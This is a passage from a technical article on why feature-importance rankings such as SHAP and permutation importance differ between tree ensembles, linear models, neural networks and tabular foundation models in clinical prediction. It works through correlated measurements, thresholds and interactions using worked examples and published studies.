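| *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy risk* | Thyroid nodules | Logistic regression with XGBoost | SHAP | 0.88 |
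| | | Logistic regression with random forest | | 0.69 |
| *Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings* | Breast cancer | XGBoost, LightGBM, random forest | Mean absolute SHAP | 0.67–0.86 |
| *Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction* | Acute heart attack | XGBoost with CatBoost | Mean absolute SHAP | 0.98 |
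| *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* | Adults in Indian informal settlements | Three boosted models | Mean absolute SHAP | 0.84–0.95 |

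## Why do correlated measurements get different credit in each model?

Correlated measurements rise and fall together, so they contain much the same information about a patient. The extreme case is a duplicate, such as one blood result recorded in two units. A model can predict equally well from either copy or any mixture of the two, so the choice depends on the algorithm that fits the model. That choice affects feature importance even when it does not affect the predictions.

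### Ridge and lasso regression

Ridge regression and the lasso, two variants of linear regression, show the contrast in its simplest form. Both minimise the prediction error plus a penalty for large coefficients, which makes them less likely to fit noise. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values.

If three copies of a measurement need a total coefficient of 6, the ridge penalty is 6² = 36 when one copy has all of it, but only 3 × 2² = 12 when each copy has 2. Ridge regression therefore spreads the coefficient evenly. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* gives the general rule that each of k identical features gets 1/k of the coefficient it would get alone.

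The lasso penalty is 6 either way, so with exact copies the result depends on details of the software. With near-copies, the lasso tends to keep whichever fits the training patients slightly better and set the others to zero. Another sample of patients could easily favour a different copy. Random forests treat duplicates somewhat like ridge regression does, while gradient boosting behaves more like the lasso.

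### Random forests

A random forest considers a random subset of features at each split, which often separates correlated features. Forests commonly use the square root of the number of features as the subset size, which gives five of the 30 in the Wisconsin breast cancer data. At 43% of splits, this subset includes at least one of the radius, perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, and in 85% of those cases it includes only one. The forest can then split on that feature without comparing it with the other two.

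Over hundreds of trees, each duplicate is chosen many times, so the credit spreads between them. When two features are perfectly correlated, about half of a forest's trees choose one and half choose the other, according to the XGBoost documentation. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, the ratio of credit between two equally good duplicates approaches 1 as the forest grows, because no tree depends on what the earlier trees chose.

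### Gradient boosting

In gradient boosting, each tree depends on the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on perimeter, its output removes part of the size signal from the errors, leaving less for area to explain in the next tree. The XGBoost documentation concludes that one of two identical features will get all the importance, though it adds that "reality is not always that simple".

A low learning rate is one reason boosting can spread credit between correlated measurements. The learning rate is the fraction of each tree's output that boosting adds to the prediction. At a rate of 0.05, a tree that captures the whole size signal removes only 5% of it, and it takes about 14 such trees to remove half. This leaves many more trees that could split on area. But if perimeter has the same small advantage in every tree, they will all still split on perimeter, so a low learning rate spreads credit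 only when something varies between the trees.

Column sampling provides such variation by hiding a random share of the features from each tree. If each tree is given 24 of 30 features, about one tree in six has area but not perimeter. This effect is much weaker than in a forest, because both features are available in 63% of the boosted trees, compared with 2% of splits in a forest that offers five features at a time. Training each tree on a random subset of patients also helps, since the best-fitting measurement may differ between subsets. Real near-duplicates also contain separate measurement noise and a little separate information, which later trees can use.

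Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, tested whether the dependence between trees concentrates credit. In simulated data with groups of five equally important features correlated at 0.9, the top feature's share of its group's credit grew as they added trees to a single boosted model. It stayed flat when they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees. Column sampling, which hides some features from each tree, weakens the concentration but doesn't remove it. A single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least repeatable rankings of any method they tried, even though it hid at least half of the features from each tree.

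The contrast with forests was much larger on the Wisconsin data, where 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9. Caraker and colleagues repeated the training 50 times on the same split of the patients. The average Spearman correlation between the feature rankings was 0.922 for random forests and 0.376 for XGBoost. Part of that gap comes from tuning, because each XGBoost repetition chose the best of 30 models with different settings. When they instead averaged SHAP values over boosted models that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation was 0.862.

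How unequal does the credit become? *The Attribution Impossibility* derives a ratio for the credit of the duplicate chosen first to that of another,

$$\frac{\text{credit of the first duplicate}}{\text{credit of another}}=\frac{1}{1-\alpha r^2}$$

where r is the correlation between them and α is the share of a feature's signal that a tree can capture. If α were 1, a correlation of 0.98 would give a ratio of about 25. But a tree with a single cut sorts patients into only two groups, and for a normally distributed measurement the best cut captures about 64% of the variation. The ratio is then about 2.6. Simulated models with a correlation of 0.95 used the favoured duplicate for 2.2 times as many splits as the others when trees were one level deep, 1.3 times as many at three levels and 2.0 times at six. The formula is only a rough guide, as the paper acknowledges, but the simulations suggest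 that boosting often gives one duplicate about twice the credit of another, which is far from giving it everything.

### Neural networks

When two exact copies of a measurement feed into the same unit of a neural network, each copy has its own weight. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its input value and to the error signal at the unit. Both copies have the same value for every patient, so both weights change by the same amount at every step. Any difference between the weights therefore comes from their random starting values, and training doesn't remove it.

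Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, just as the ridge penalty shrinks coefficients. The shared part of the two weights keeps growing back because it helps the predictions. The difference between them doesn't help, so it fades:

$$(w_1-w_2)_{\text{after } t \text{ steps}}=(1-\eta\lambda)^t\,(w_1-w_2)_{\text{at the start}}$$

Here η is the step size and λ is the decay strength. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) proves that weights on irrelevant parts of the input shrink exponentially in this way in linear networks. Under somewhat narrower conditions, the result also holds for networks whose units replace negative sums with zero.

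The difference can shrink slowly even though it shrinks exponentially. If η and λ are both 0.01, halving it takes about 6,900 steps. With 400 patients in batches of 32, that is more than 500 passes through the data, and many networks stop training sooner. The credit will still be nearly equal if the starting weights are small. For example, if they start at 0.1 and −0.1 and training adds 2 to each, they end at 2.1 and 1.9.

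When duplicate measurements get nearly equal credit, their order still depends on chance. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei swapped ranks in 40% of comparisons between retrained networks, not much less often than in XGBoost. Recomputing SHAP for one fixed network with different background data never changed their order, so SHAP didn't cause the swaps. But random starting weights may not explain all of them, because the study generally changed the split of patients along with the seed.

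### How splitting the credit changes the ranking

If two models only swap the ranks of duplicate measurements, the difference matters little to a clinician. But a model that spreads credit across the duplicates can rank unrelated features higher or lower than a model that concentrates it on one, as a small linear example shows.

Three features are copies of one measurement, standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A fourth standardised feature is independent of them. The outcome depends on the copied measurement with a total coefficient of 6 and on the independent feature with a coefficient of 1. One model gives the first copy a coefficient of 6 and the other two 0, while another model gives each copy a coefficient of 2.

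For a patient with a value of 1.5 on the copied measurement and −1 on the independent feature, both models predict 6 × 1.5 − 1 = 8. In a linear model with standardised features, a SHAP value is the coefficient times the patient's value. The SHAP values are therefore 9, 0, 0 and −1 in the first model and 3, 3, 3 and −1 in the second. The copies' SHAP values add up to 9 in both. For every real patient, the two models give the same prediction and the same SHAP total for the copies, because the copies always have equal values. The predictions differ only when an importance measure creates artificial patients whose copies have unequal values.

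If the measurements have distributions of the same shape, mean absolute SHAP ranks them by the size of their coefficients. The table also includes a version where the copied measurement has a total coefficient of only 2.

| Total for the copies | How the model assigns it | Coefficients of the copies | Independent feature | Rank of the independent feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Concentrated | 6, 0, 0 | 1 | 2nd |
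| 6 | Spread | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 4th |
| 2 | Concentrated | 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 2nd |
| 2 | Spread | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 1 | 1st |

Spreading a total of 6 across the copies moves the independent feature from second place to last, while spreading a total of 2 moves it to first. The direction depends on whether each copy's share is still larger than the independent coefficient. A reader therefore can't tell whether to move independent features up or down in a forest's ranking without knowing how strong the duplicated signal is and how many copies share it.

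Grouping the copies removes the disagreement. If the analyst adds up their SHAP values for each patient and then averages the absolute totals, the group scores six times as much as the independent feature in both models, or twice as much in the weaker case. The order matters because a third model could make the same predictions with coefficients of 8, −2 and 0 for the copies, which also add up to 6. Taking absolute values before adding would give that group a score based on 10 instead of 6.

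### The breast cancer comparison

The size measurements in the Wisconsin data are nearly duplicates. If cell nuclei were perfect circles, radius would determine both perimeter and area, and all three would put the patients in the same order. Any cut a tree made on one would have an exact equivalent on the others. Real nuclei come close, since the perimeter and area of the largest ones correlate at 0.98.

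*Explainable machine learning for breast cancer prediction in resource-constrained settings* compared how three tree-based models of these data ranked features by mean absolute SHAP value. The models performed about equally well, with AUCs of 0.989 to 0.996. The table shows ten of the features. "Worst" means the average of the three largest values in a sample, and "area error" is the standard error of the nuclear area.

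| Feature | XGBoost | LightGBM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst area | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst radius | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Area error | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Mean area | 12 | 19 | 9 |
| Worst concave points | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Worst texture | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Mean smoothness | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| Worst symmetry | 13 | 12 | 19 |
| Compactness error | 15 | 13 | 28 |

Worst texture, which reflects variation in grey levels within the nuclei, ranked 4th in XGBoost and 6th in LightGBM but only 12th in the random forest. Spreading credit across correlated measurements would produce this pattern when the duplicated signal is strong, as in the first half of the worked example. Only two size measurements ranked above texture in XGBoost, while at least five did in the forest. Three other features also ranked above texture in the forest, but the published table doesn't name them because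 it covers only XGBoost's top 15. If spreading explains the pattern, mean radius and mean perimeter are probably among them.

The rest of the ranking fits too. Seven features in the paper's table measure neither size nor concavity, and the forest ranks all of them lower than both boosted models do. It ranks all five size measurements at least as high as LightGBM does. XGBoost also seems to concentrate credit on some of the correlated measurements. Judging by the paper's test statistics, worst perimeter, worst radius and worst area separate malignant from benign samples almost equally well on their own, with AUCs of about 0.975, 0.970 and 0.970. Yet in XGBoost, worst perimeter has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.932 and worst radius only 0.436. The credit is unequal but spread over several measurements, as expected with this model's learning rate of 0.05 and its random sampling of 80% of the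 columns and rows.

This explanation is an inference from the published ranks, and the researchers did not test it. Boosting could also favour texture even if no measurements were duplicated. Once the early trees have used nuclear size, later trees are fitted to the remaining errors, whereas every tree in a forest is fitted to the original outcome. Adding up the SHAP values of the size measurements, or refitting the models with only one of them, would help to separate the two explanations. If duplication is the cause, texture should then rise in the forest's ranking.

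Two of the study's published Spearman correlations, which cover only XGBoost's top 15 features, don't match the ranks in its table. Those ranks give 0.90 instead of 0.86 for XGBoost and LightGBM, and 0.78 instead of 0.67 for LightGBM and the forest. By the table's ranks, mean area, a size measurement, accounts for just over half of the disagreement between LightGBM and the forest, ranking 19th in one and 9th in the other.

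Agreement between the three models in the SHAP comparison is weak evidence that a feature reflects biology. All three are tree ensembles trained on the same 455 samples, so they share many tendencies of tree-building, and any peculiarities of those samples can affect them all. The researchers argue that features with high importance in several algorithms are "more likely to reflect genuine biological signals", and their top three features (worst perimeter, worst concave points and worst area) do match what pathologists look for. The comparison left out logistic regression, which had the highest accuracy in the study, with 112 of 114 test samples correct.

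A consensus ranking can also penalise a feature for having no duplicates. Worst texture ranks lower in the average because the forest places it 12th, which may reflect the number of size measurements in the dataset more than the feature's relevance to cancer. Agreement on perimeter and area supports the claim that large nuclei predict malignancy, but it can't show that perimeter matters in some way that radius doesn't.

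### Permutation importance of correlated features

Duplicates affect permutation importance differently, because a model can still use the other copies when the analyst shuffles one. In scikit-learn's worked example *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a random forest fitted to the Wisconsin data classifies 97% of test samples correctly. Yet shuffling any single feature lowers its accuracy on the training data by at most 0.012, which would mean that no feature matters if taken literally.

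Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out how this happens when the outcome is a number and all variables follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose that m standardised features all have covariance τ with the outcome and correlation c with one another. If the model is the best possible predictor, each feature's permutation importance, measured as the increase in squared error, is

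$$I = 2\left(\frac{\tau}{1-c+mc}\right)^2$$

A feature's importance falls as its correlation with the other features in its group rises and as the group gets larger. In one of their examples, two features have covariance 0.7 with the outcome and correlate at 0.9 with each other, while four independent features have covariance 0.6 with the outcome. The formula gives an importance of 0.27 for each correlated feature and 0.72 for each independent one. If the analyst removes one of the correlated features and refits the model, the other's importance rises to 0.98, the highest of the five remaining features.

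Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, that permutation importance in forests overestimates correlated features. They simulated an outcome from 12 features, four of which correlated at 0.9. One of those four had a coefficient of zero, yet the forests gave it considerable importance because they used it as a substitute when a stronger feature was unavailable at a split.

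The two results are compatible because the analyses hold different quantities constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each feature's covariance with the outcome, so its coefficient must shrink as the correlation rises, whereas Strobl and colleagues fix the coefficients, so a correlated feature gains covariance with the outcome from its neighbours. In Strobl and colleagues' simulation, the feature with a zero coefficient has a covariance of 10.8 with the outcome, compared with 5 in absolute size for an independent feature whose coefficient is −5. Gregorutti and colleagues' formula also assumes the best possible predictor, which would give a feature with a zero coefficient no importance. A forest that chooses each split from a few features falls short of that predictor, and Strobl and colleagues found the effect of correlation strongest when each split had the fewest features to choose from.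 Gregorutti and colleagues could not derive an equivalent formula for yes-or-no outcomes, the usual kind in clinical prediction, and relied on simulations instead.

Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among cases that are similar on the features correlated with it. For the breast data, this would mean shuffling perimeter among samples with similar area. Each near-duplicate would then score close to zero, because none adds much to the others. On a dataset of 310 protein fragments with 104 features, switching to this method moved one feature from 11th place to 7th, above two others that were correlated with influential features. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) added a threshold that can be adjusted to make the measure reflect more of a feature's overall usefulness or more of what it adds to the other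 features.

The kind of importance a clinician needs depends on the decision. A hospital choosing a single cheap test wants to know how well it predicts by itself, so a good substitute for another test is valuable. A hospital deciding whether to add a test to an existing panel needs to know how much it would improve on the panel's predictions. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* argues that whether the extra credit for correlated features is a bias or a benefit depends on the application.

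Grouping also works for permutation importance, but the analyst has to shuffle the whole group together, keeping each patient's set of values intact. Adding up the separate scores gives the wrong answer. In the worked example, where the coefficients total 6, a copy that holds the whole coefficient scores 2 × 6² = 72. When the coefficient is split equally among the three copies, each scores 2 × 2² = 8, for a sum of only 24. Shuffling the three copies together gives 72 in both models.

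### What grouping and dropping cost

Unlike dropping features, grouping them leaves the model unchanged and affects only how a study reports importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends reporting a group's total importance and an estimate of how often retraining changes how its features rank. This shows readers that nuclear size matters, but that the data can't be used to determine which size measurement matters most.

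The analyst still has to decide which measurements to group, and a high correlation alone is not enough reason to group them. In the Wisconsin data, mean area and mean concave points correlate at 0.82, but their order of importance changed in only 2% of comparisons between retrained models, so merging them would hide a stable difference. Correlated measurements can also have separate clinical meanings. For example, doctors use the ratio between the liver enzymes AST and ALT as a clue to the cause of liver damage. A single score for "liver enzymes" would hide whether a model used that ratio.

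Dropping near-duplicates often reduces accuracy very little. In the scikit-learn example, keeping one feature from each cluster of correlated features left accuracy at 97%. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* simulated a harder case, with only three outcome events per feature and four features that correlated at 0.8 but each had its own effect. The lasso, which tended to keep an arbitrary subset of the four, reached a median AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.872 for ridge regression, but its typical error in the predicted risks was about 15% larger (0.075 against 0.065). The AUC may therefore understate the harm of dropping features in a study that needs accurate risks for individual patients.

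A shorter list can also mislead readers about the measurements it omits. If a study keeps AST and drops a closely related enzyme, someone who sees only the final ranking may conclude that the dropped enzyme is uninformative. Another hospital may not measure the feature that the study kept. Clinicians can choose which measurement to keep by cost, availability and reliability, which are better reasons than a tiny advantage in one small sample, and the paper can list the measurements that were dropped.

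Removing correlated features can make the ranking of the remaining ones more robust. In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) removed features from random forest models of medical data and checked how well the rest kept their order. The more correlated features they eliminated beforehand, the better the order generally held up relative to a test in which they removed patients instead. This trend appeared in 16 of 20 comparisons across five datasets, with exceptions where the strictest cut-off left too few features.

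They excluded a sixth dataset, the UCI heart failure records, because few of its features were correlated. Near-duplicate measurements are therefore unlikely to be the main reason tree-based and linear models disagreed about ejection fraction on those records.

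## How do the shapes a model can fit change its ranking?

In the heart failure records, a linear model fits a straight line to the effect of ejection fraction. If the risk of death rises steeply as ejection fraction falls below some value but barely changes above it, the line will be too shallow below that value and too steep above it. A tree can split at that value. The two models can then give ejection fraction different importance even though no other measurement duplicates it.

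### Steps, curves and straight lines

A decision tree predicts the same risk for every patient in the same final group, so its predictions change in steps. It can fit a threshold with one cut but needs many to fit a gradual slope. Trees also easily fit interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, as when a drug harms only patients with weak kidneys. A tree can cut on kidney function first and then on the drug only within the weak-kidney group.

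Logistic regression, which is linear on the log-odds scale, misses curves and interactions unless the analyst adds terms for them. A neural network can in principle fit almost any shape, but training tends to produce smooth curves that round off sharp corners.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, tested this tendency by smoothing the training outcomes, replacing each with a weighted average over similar cases. Light smoothing clearly lowered the accuracy of tree-based models but hardly affected the networks, which suggests that the networks had not learned the sharp patterns. Tree-based models were more accurate across the 45 datasets. But the researchers aimed to exclude tables with fewer than 3,000 rows and left very small ones as an open question, so their result did not cover a typical clinical study.

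Newer networks have since caught up in accuracy. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 small and medium-sized tables, found that recent networks matched or outperformed boosted trees. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the best of three boosted models, the best of several networks and a pretrained model called TabPFN on 1,815 tables, and each performed best on about a third of them. A basic two-layer network still did poorly, so a clinical study that uses one may be comparing rankings from models of unequal accuracy.

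The difference in shape is visible in the SHAP values. In the Alzheimer's data, Lin and Fukuyama found that the decision tree's SHAP values formed separate clumps, one for each final group of the tree, while the network's values ran continuously from patients with mild impairment to those with dementia.

### A threshold that a line can't follow

Suppose a blood marker takes values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a risk score is 1 for patients below 0.1 and 0 for everyone else. A tree fits this exactly with one split. When features are independent and their effects add up, a feature's SHAP value for a patient is its contribution to that patient's prediction minus its average contribution. The average score here is 0.1, so the marker's SHAP value is 0.9 for the lowest tenth of patients and −0.1 for the rest. The mean absolute SHAP value is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

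The slope of the best straight line is the covariance of marker and score divided by the variance of the marker:

$$\text{slope}=\frac{0.005-0.5\times 0.1}{1/12}=-0.54$$

A patient's SHAP value is then −0.54 times the difference between the marker and its average of 0.5. The absolute difference averages 0.25, so the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.135.

If half the patients, independently of the marker, also have a symptom that raises the score by 0.3, both models fit its effect exactly and give it SHAP values of 0.15 or −0.15. The tree therefore ranks the marker first, while the linear model ranks the symptom first. The table adds three other shapes.

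| Fitted shape for the marker | Marker | Symptom | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, cut at 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.15 | Marker |
| Straight line | 0.135 | 0.15 | Symptom |
| Falling line that flattens at 0.6 | 0.165 | 0.15 | Marker |
| Falling line that flattens at 0.8 | 0.145 | 0.15 | Symptom |
| Tree, cut at 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.15 | Symptom |

The two lines that flatten represent a heavily regularised network. Its training penalises large weights, which keeps its fit close to a straight line. The marker's importance in this network is between its importance in the tree and in the straight line, and either feature can rank first. In a lightly regularised network, the marker's importance can fall outside that range. If the line flattens at 0.3, the marker's importance is 0.19, slightly more than in the tree, because the network predicts a raised score for many more patients.

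The last row shows that a tree can also miss the threshold. Software often requires a minimum number of patients in each final group, and *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) includes 10 and 30 as the options for this minimum in LightGBM. With 100 patients and a minimum of 30, no cut can fall below about 0.3. The lower group then contains ten patients who score 1 and twenty who score 0, and the marker drops to second place, as it does when a line replaces the tree.

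On data as clean as this, the tree would predict far better and few analysts would keep the line, but real effects are usually weaker. Suppose a marker below 0.1 raises the risk of death from 20% to 40%, and the symptom adds 6 percentage points. Every importance shrinks to a fifth, so the two models still disagree about the order. But their mean squared errors are now 0.183 and 0.186, a difference too small to detect with a test set of 100 patients. Importance shrinks in proportion to the effect, while the extra error from fitting the wrong shape shrinks with the square of the effect. When effects are weak, two models can therefore easily be about equally accurate and still rank the features differently.

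A U-shaped effect is worse for a linear model. If the score is 1 when the marker is below 0.1 or above 0.9, the best line is flat and the marker's importance is zero, compared with 0.32 in a tree. Logistic regression fails in the same way. For many measurements, such as blood potassium, both very low and very high values are dangerous. A U-shape might help explain why LightGBM and logistic regression disagreed about body mass index in the heart attack data, but the index's overlap with other features is an equally plausible reason.

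### Outliers and uninformative features

A tree uses only the order of a feature's values, so replacing D-dimer with its logarithm doesn't change how the tree can divide the training patients. In a linear model, the replacement changes both the fit and the SHAP values. Suppose 99 patients have D-dimer values about 0.5 above or below an average of 1, and one patient has a value of 20. In a linear model, this patient alone contributes more than a quarter of the feature's mean absolute SHAP value. In a tree, the patient counts no more than any other patient above the highest cut.

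Neural networks are sensitive to extreme values, so analysts usually rescale the features first. Jiang and colleagues found that boosted trees tended to outperform networks on datasets with more skewed features, which they attributed to the trees' use of rank order. This explanation is doubtful because, for all models, they clipped each numerical feature to the range between its 5th and 95th percentiles and then evened out its distribution, so the networks didn't receive the outliers either. Perhaps the trees did better because skewed features tend to have more irregular relationships with the outcome. Clipping also prevents any model from distinguishing the highest 1% of creatinine values from the rest of the top 5%.

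Uninformative features are a separate problem for basic networks. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that adding columns of random numbers widened the networks' disadvantage and that removing weak features narrowed it. They attribute this to the network's first layer, which computes weighted sums and so learns equally well from the original columns or from mixtures such as age plus platelet count. When they replaced all columns with random mixtures, the networks became more accurate than the trees, which can split on only one column at a time. A method that learns equally well from columns and mixtures has to work out from the data which combinations are useless, and in the worst case the number of patients it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of useless features.

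With 300 patients, a basic network will probably leave some weight on uninformative features, which pushes them up its ranking. Random forests can also rank such features too high, because when every feature available at a split is uninformative, the tree has to split on one of them or stop. Boosted trees that can choose from all the features avoid this problem, though they can still pick up chance patterns. Screening features before fitting should reduce this source of disagreement.

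### Does the gap close with more patients?

If the disagreement between trees and linear models came only from noise, it would fade as datasets grew. A theorem by Thackshanaramana states that it doesn't. The theorem defines the agreement gap as

$$\Delta=\rho_{\text{tree, tree}}-\rho_{\text{tree, linear}}$$

where each ρ is the expected Spearman correlation between the SHAP values of two models that give every case the same label. If the true relation contains at least one interaction, Δ stays above some positive constant no matter how large the dataset becomes.

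The argument starts from the SHAP values of a linear model. With coefficient w for feature i, they are

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i)$$

so a patient's SHAP value for D-dimer depends only on how far her own D-dimer is from the average. In a tree-based model that has learned an interaction between features i and j, the value is roughly

$$\phi_i\approx \beta_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i)+\alpha_{ij}\,(x_i-\bar x_i)(x_j-\bar x_j)$$

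The second term also depends on feature j, and a linear model has no corresponding term. As the data grow, two tree-based models approach the same function, so their agreement approaches 1. According to the proof, the agreement between a tree-based model and a linear model stays below 1, and this gap is proportional to the strength of the interaction.

A strong interaction behaves as the theorem describes. In one example, three independent yes-or-no features, A, B and C, are each present in half the patients, and the average risk is 50%. Risk is 20 percentage points above average for patients who have both A and B or neither, and 20 points below for those with exactly one. Having C adds 5 points and lacking it subtracts 5. A tree-based model gives A and B a mean absolute SHAP of 10 points each and C only 5. A linear model gives A and B zero, because neither predicts risk alone, and ranks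 C first, even with data from a million patients.

Weak interactions are a problem for the theorem. In the next example, B raises the risk only in patients who also have A, and the four combinations of A and B are equally common. The tree fits the true risks exactly. SHAP values are in percentage points.

| Patient has | Tree's prediction | Linear prediction | SHAP for A and B, tree | SHAP for A and B, linear |
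|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75% | 70% | 17.5 and 7.5 | 15 and 5 |
| A only | 55% | 60% | 12.5 and −7.5 | 15 and −5 |
| B only | 35% | 40% | −17.5 and 2.5 | −15 and 5 |
| Neither | 35% | 30% | −12.5 and −2.5 | −15 and −5 |

The two models order A and B the same way in all four groups, and they put the same patients above 50%. The gap is zero even though the relation contains an interaction. The proof wrongly assumes that the interaction outweighs the feature's own effect in a share of patients proportional to the interaction's strength. When measurements have a limited range, that share can be zero.

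The theorem's converse, that the gap disappears when the true relation has no interactions, also fails. The effects of the marker and the symptom add up without interacting, yet the two models still rank the two features differently with unlimited data. In the milder version, both models put every patient below 50%, so they also meet the requirement of equal labels. Whether an interaction exists also depends on the scale, because effects that add up in log-odds do not add up in percentage points.

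Two classes of model can permanently rank features differently when the best functions they can fit differ enough to reorder the features. An interaction, a threshold or a U-shaped relationship can cause this. An analyst can often remove the cause by adding the missing curve or interaction to the linear model.

### Trees and networks have no permanent gap

SHAP values depend on a model only through its predictions. If a neural network and a boosted model gave the same prediction for every possible combination of feature values, their SHAP values would be identical under the same explainer and background data. If their SHAP values differ under those conditions, the models must make different predictions for some combinations, even if their accuracy is similar.

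Large tree ensembles and large neural networks can both approximate almost any function. Thackshanaramana's theorem makes an exception for two classes that can approximate the same functions, so it does not imply a permanent gap between trees and networks. The paper nevertheless presents their low agreement as confirmation of the theorem. The correlation of about 0.51 reported earlier must come from limited data, limited model size or training.

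When the signal is strong, these limits may not affect the top of the ranking. Lin and Fukuyama simulated 1,500 cases with ten features. Only two of the features mattered much, and those two interacted. A decision tree reached 89% accuracy, XGBoost 94% and a neural network 96%. All three ranked the same two features highest, despite fitting different shapes. On clinical data with a few hundred patients and several moderate predictors, the fitted functions can differ much more.

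### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. The user gives it past patients' records and outcomes, along with a new patient's record, and it returns a probability without further training. TabPFN and TabICL are two such models. Both suit small datasets, although the current TabICLv2 has a documented minimum of 300 training rows.

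Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that the model's assumptions come from the artificial tables used to train it. To make each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, feeds random noise into its starting points, and passes the values through randomly chosen functions. It then picks some of the resulting variables as features and one as the outcome. After training on many of these tables, the model roughly averages over the kinds of relationship they contained, giving more weight to those that fit the patient data. With few patients, the data rule out few relationships, so the choice of artificial tables has more influence on the prediction and probably on the feature ranking.

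Other developers generate their artificial tables differently. Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut note in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) that it is unclear which approach works best across clinical fields. Prior Labs changed its generator for TabPFN-3, adding rapid oscillations and patterns over time and space. Two versions of TabPFN could therefore rank the same patients' features differently. The original paper, *TabPFN* (2022), reported that uninformative features reduced the first version's accuracy, as they do for basic neural networks, but barely changed LightGBM's. It suggested addressing this by adding more such features to the artificial tables.

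These models are about as accurate as boosted trees on small clinical datasets. The table shows scores from *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026). MIMIC and eICU are large intensive care databases.

| Data | XGBoost | LightGBM | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.819 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.901 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
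| MIMIC | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.792 |
| eICU | 0.792 | 0.789 | 0.759 |

TabPFN-3 leads on the diabetes and heart disease data by less than the reported spread of the scores, and falls behind on the intensive care data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found a similar trend outside medicine. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 classification tables, by a margin that tended to shrink as the tables grew.

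Ebrahim compared foundation models with logistic regression on simulated patients whose true risks were known. The 48 main scenarios had 200 to 3,000 patients and included linear, curved and interacting effects. In 44 of them, TabPFN-3.5 came about as close to the true risks as a penalised logistic regression without curves or interactions. It came closer in the other four, which all had 200 patients and only about six events. The margin for a tie was so wide that in 12 scenarios even the true risks counted as no better than logistic regression. A model that fits a smooth curve to each feature did worst with 200 patients, which shows how much flexibility can reduce accuracy in a small sample.

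Ebrahim did not compute feature importance, but the results are relevant to it. If a straight-line model and a pretrained network come equally close to the truth when the true effects are curved, accuracy is little help to a small study in choosing between the shapes they fit or the feature rankings that follow.

Little published work compares the feature importances of foundation models with those of trees. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built a foundation model that outputs approximate SHAP values with each prediction. On data from 768 people tested for diabetes and 583 tested for liver disease, these values had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with KernelSHAP. But both sets of values came from the same model, so the correlation measures how closely the approximation matches KernelSHAP, not whether a foundation model and a forest rely on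 the same features. A direct comparison would require running KernelSHAP on both models.

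## How much of the disagreement comes from the importance measure?

Published comparisons often pair each model with whichever importance measure is easiest to compute for it, such as coefficients for a linear model, TreeSHAP for gradient boosting and a gradient-based method for a neural network. If the rankings differ, the cause may be the models, the measures or both.

Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, made such a comparison with records from two Queensland hospitals. At a children's hospital they predicted readmission within 30 days, and at the other, whether an adult inpatient would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours. They ranked the features of a lasso model by its coefficients, those of XGBoost by SHAP, and those of a neural network by Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes the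 network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs. The table shows the top five features for readmission.

| Rank | Lasso (coefficients) | XGBoost (SHAP) | Network (Deep Taylor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous inpatient stays | Previous inpatient stays | Previous inpatient stays |
| 2 | Previous inpatient stays, squared | Number of unique pathology tests | Emergency department visits |
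| 3 | Number of unique pathology tests | Elective status: not assigned | Age |
| 4 | Admission source | Length of stay | Previous inpatient stays, squared |
| 5 | Elective status: not assigned | Planned the same day | Elective status: emergency |

XGBoost shares three of its top five features with the lasso but only one with the network. At least one of the differences probably comes from the models rather than the importance measure. A tree can split the patients the same way using a count or its square, because both put the patients in the same order, whereas the lasso needs the square to fit a curve. The other differences could come from either.

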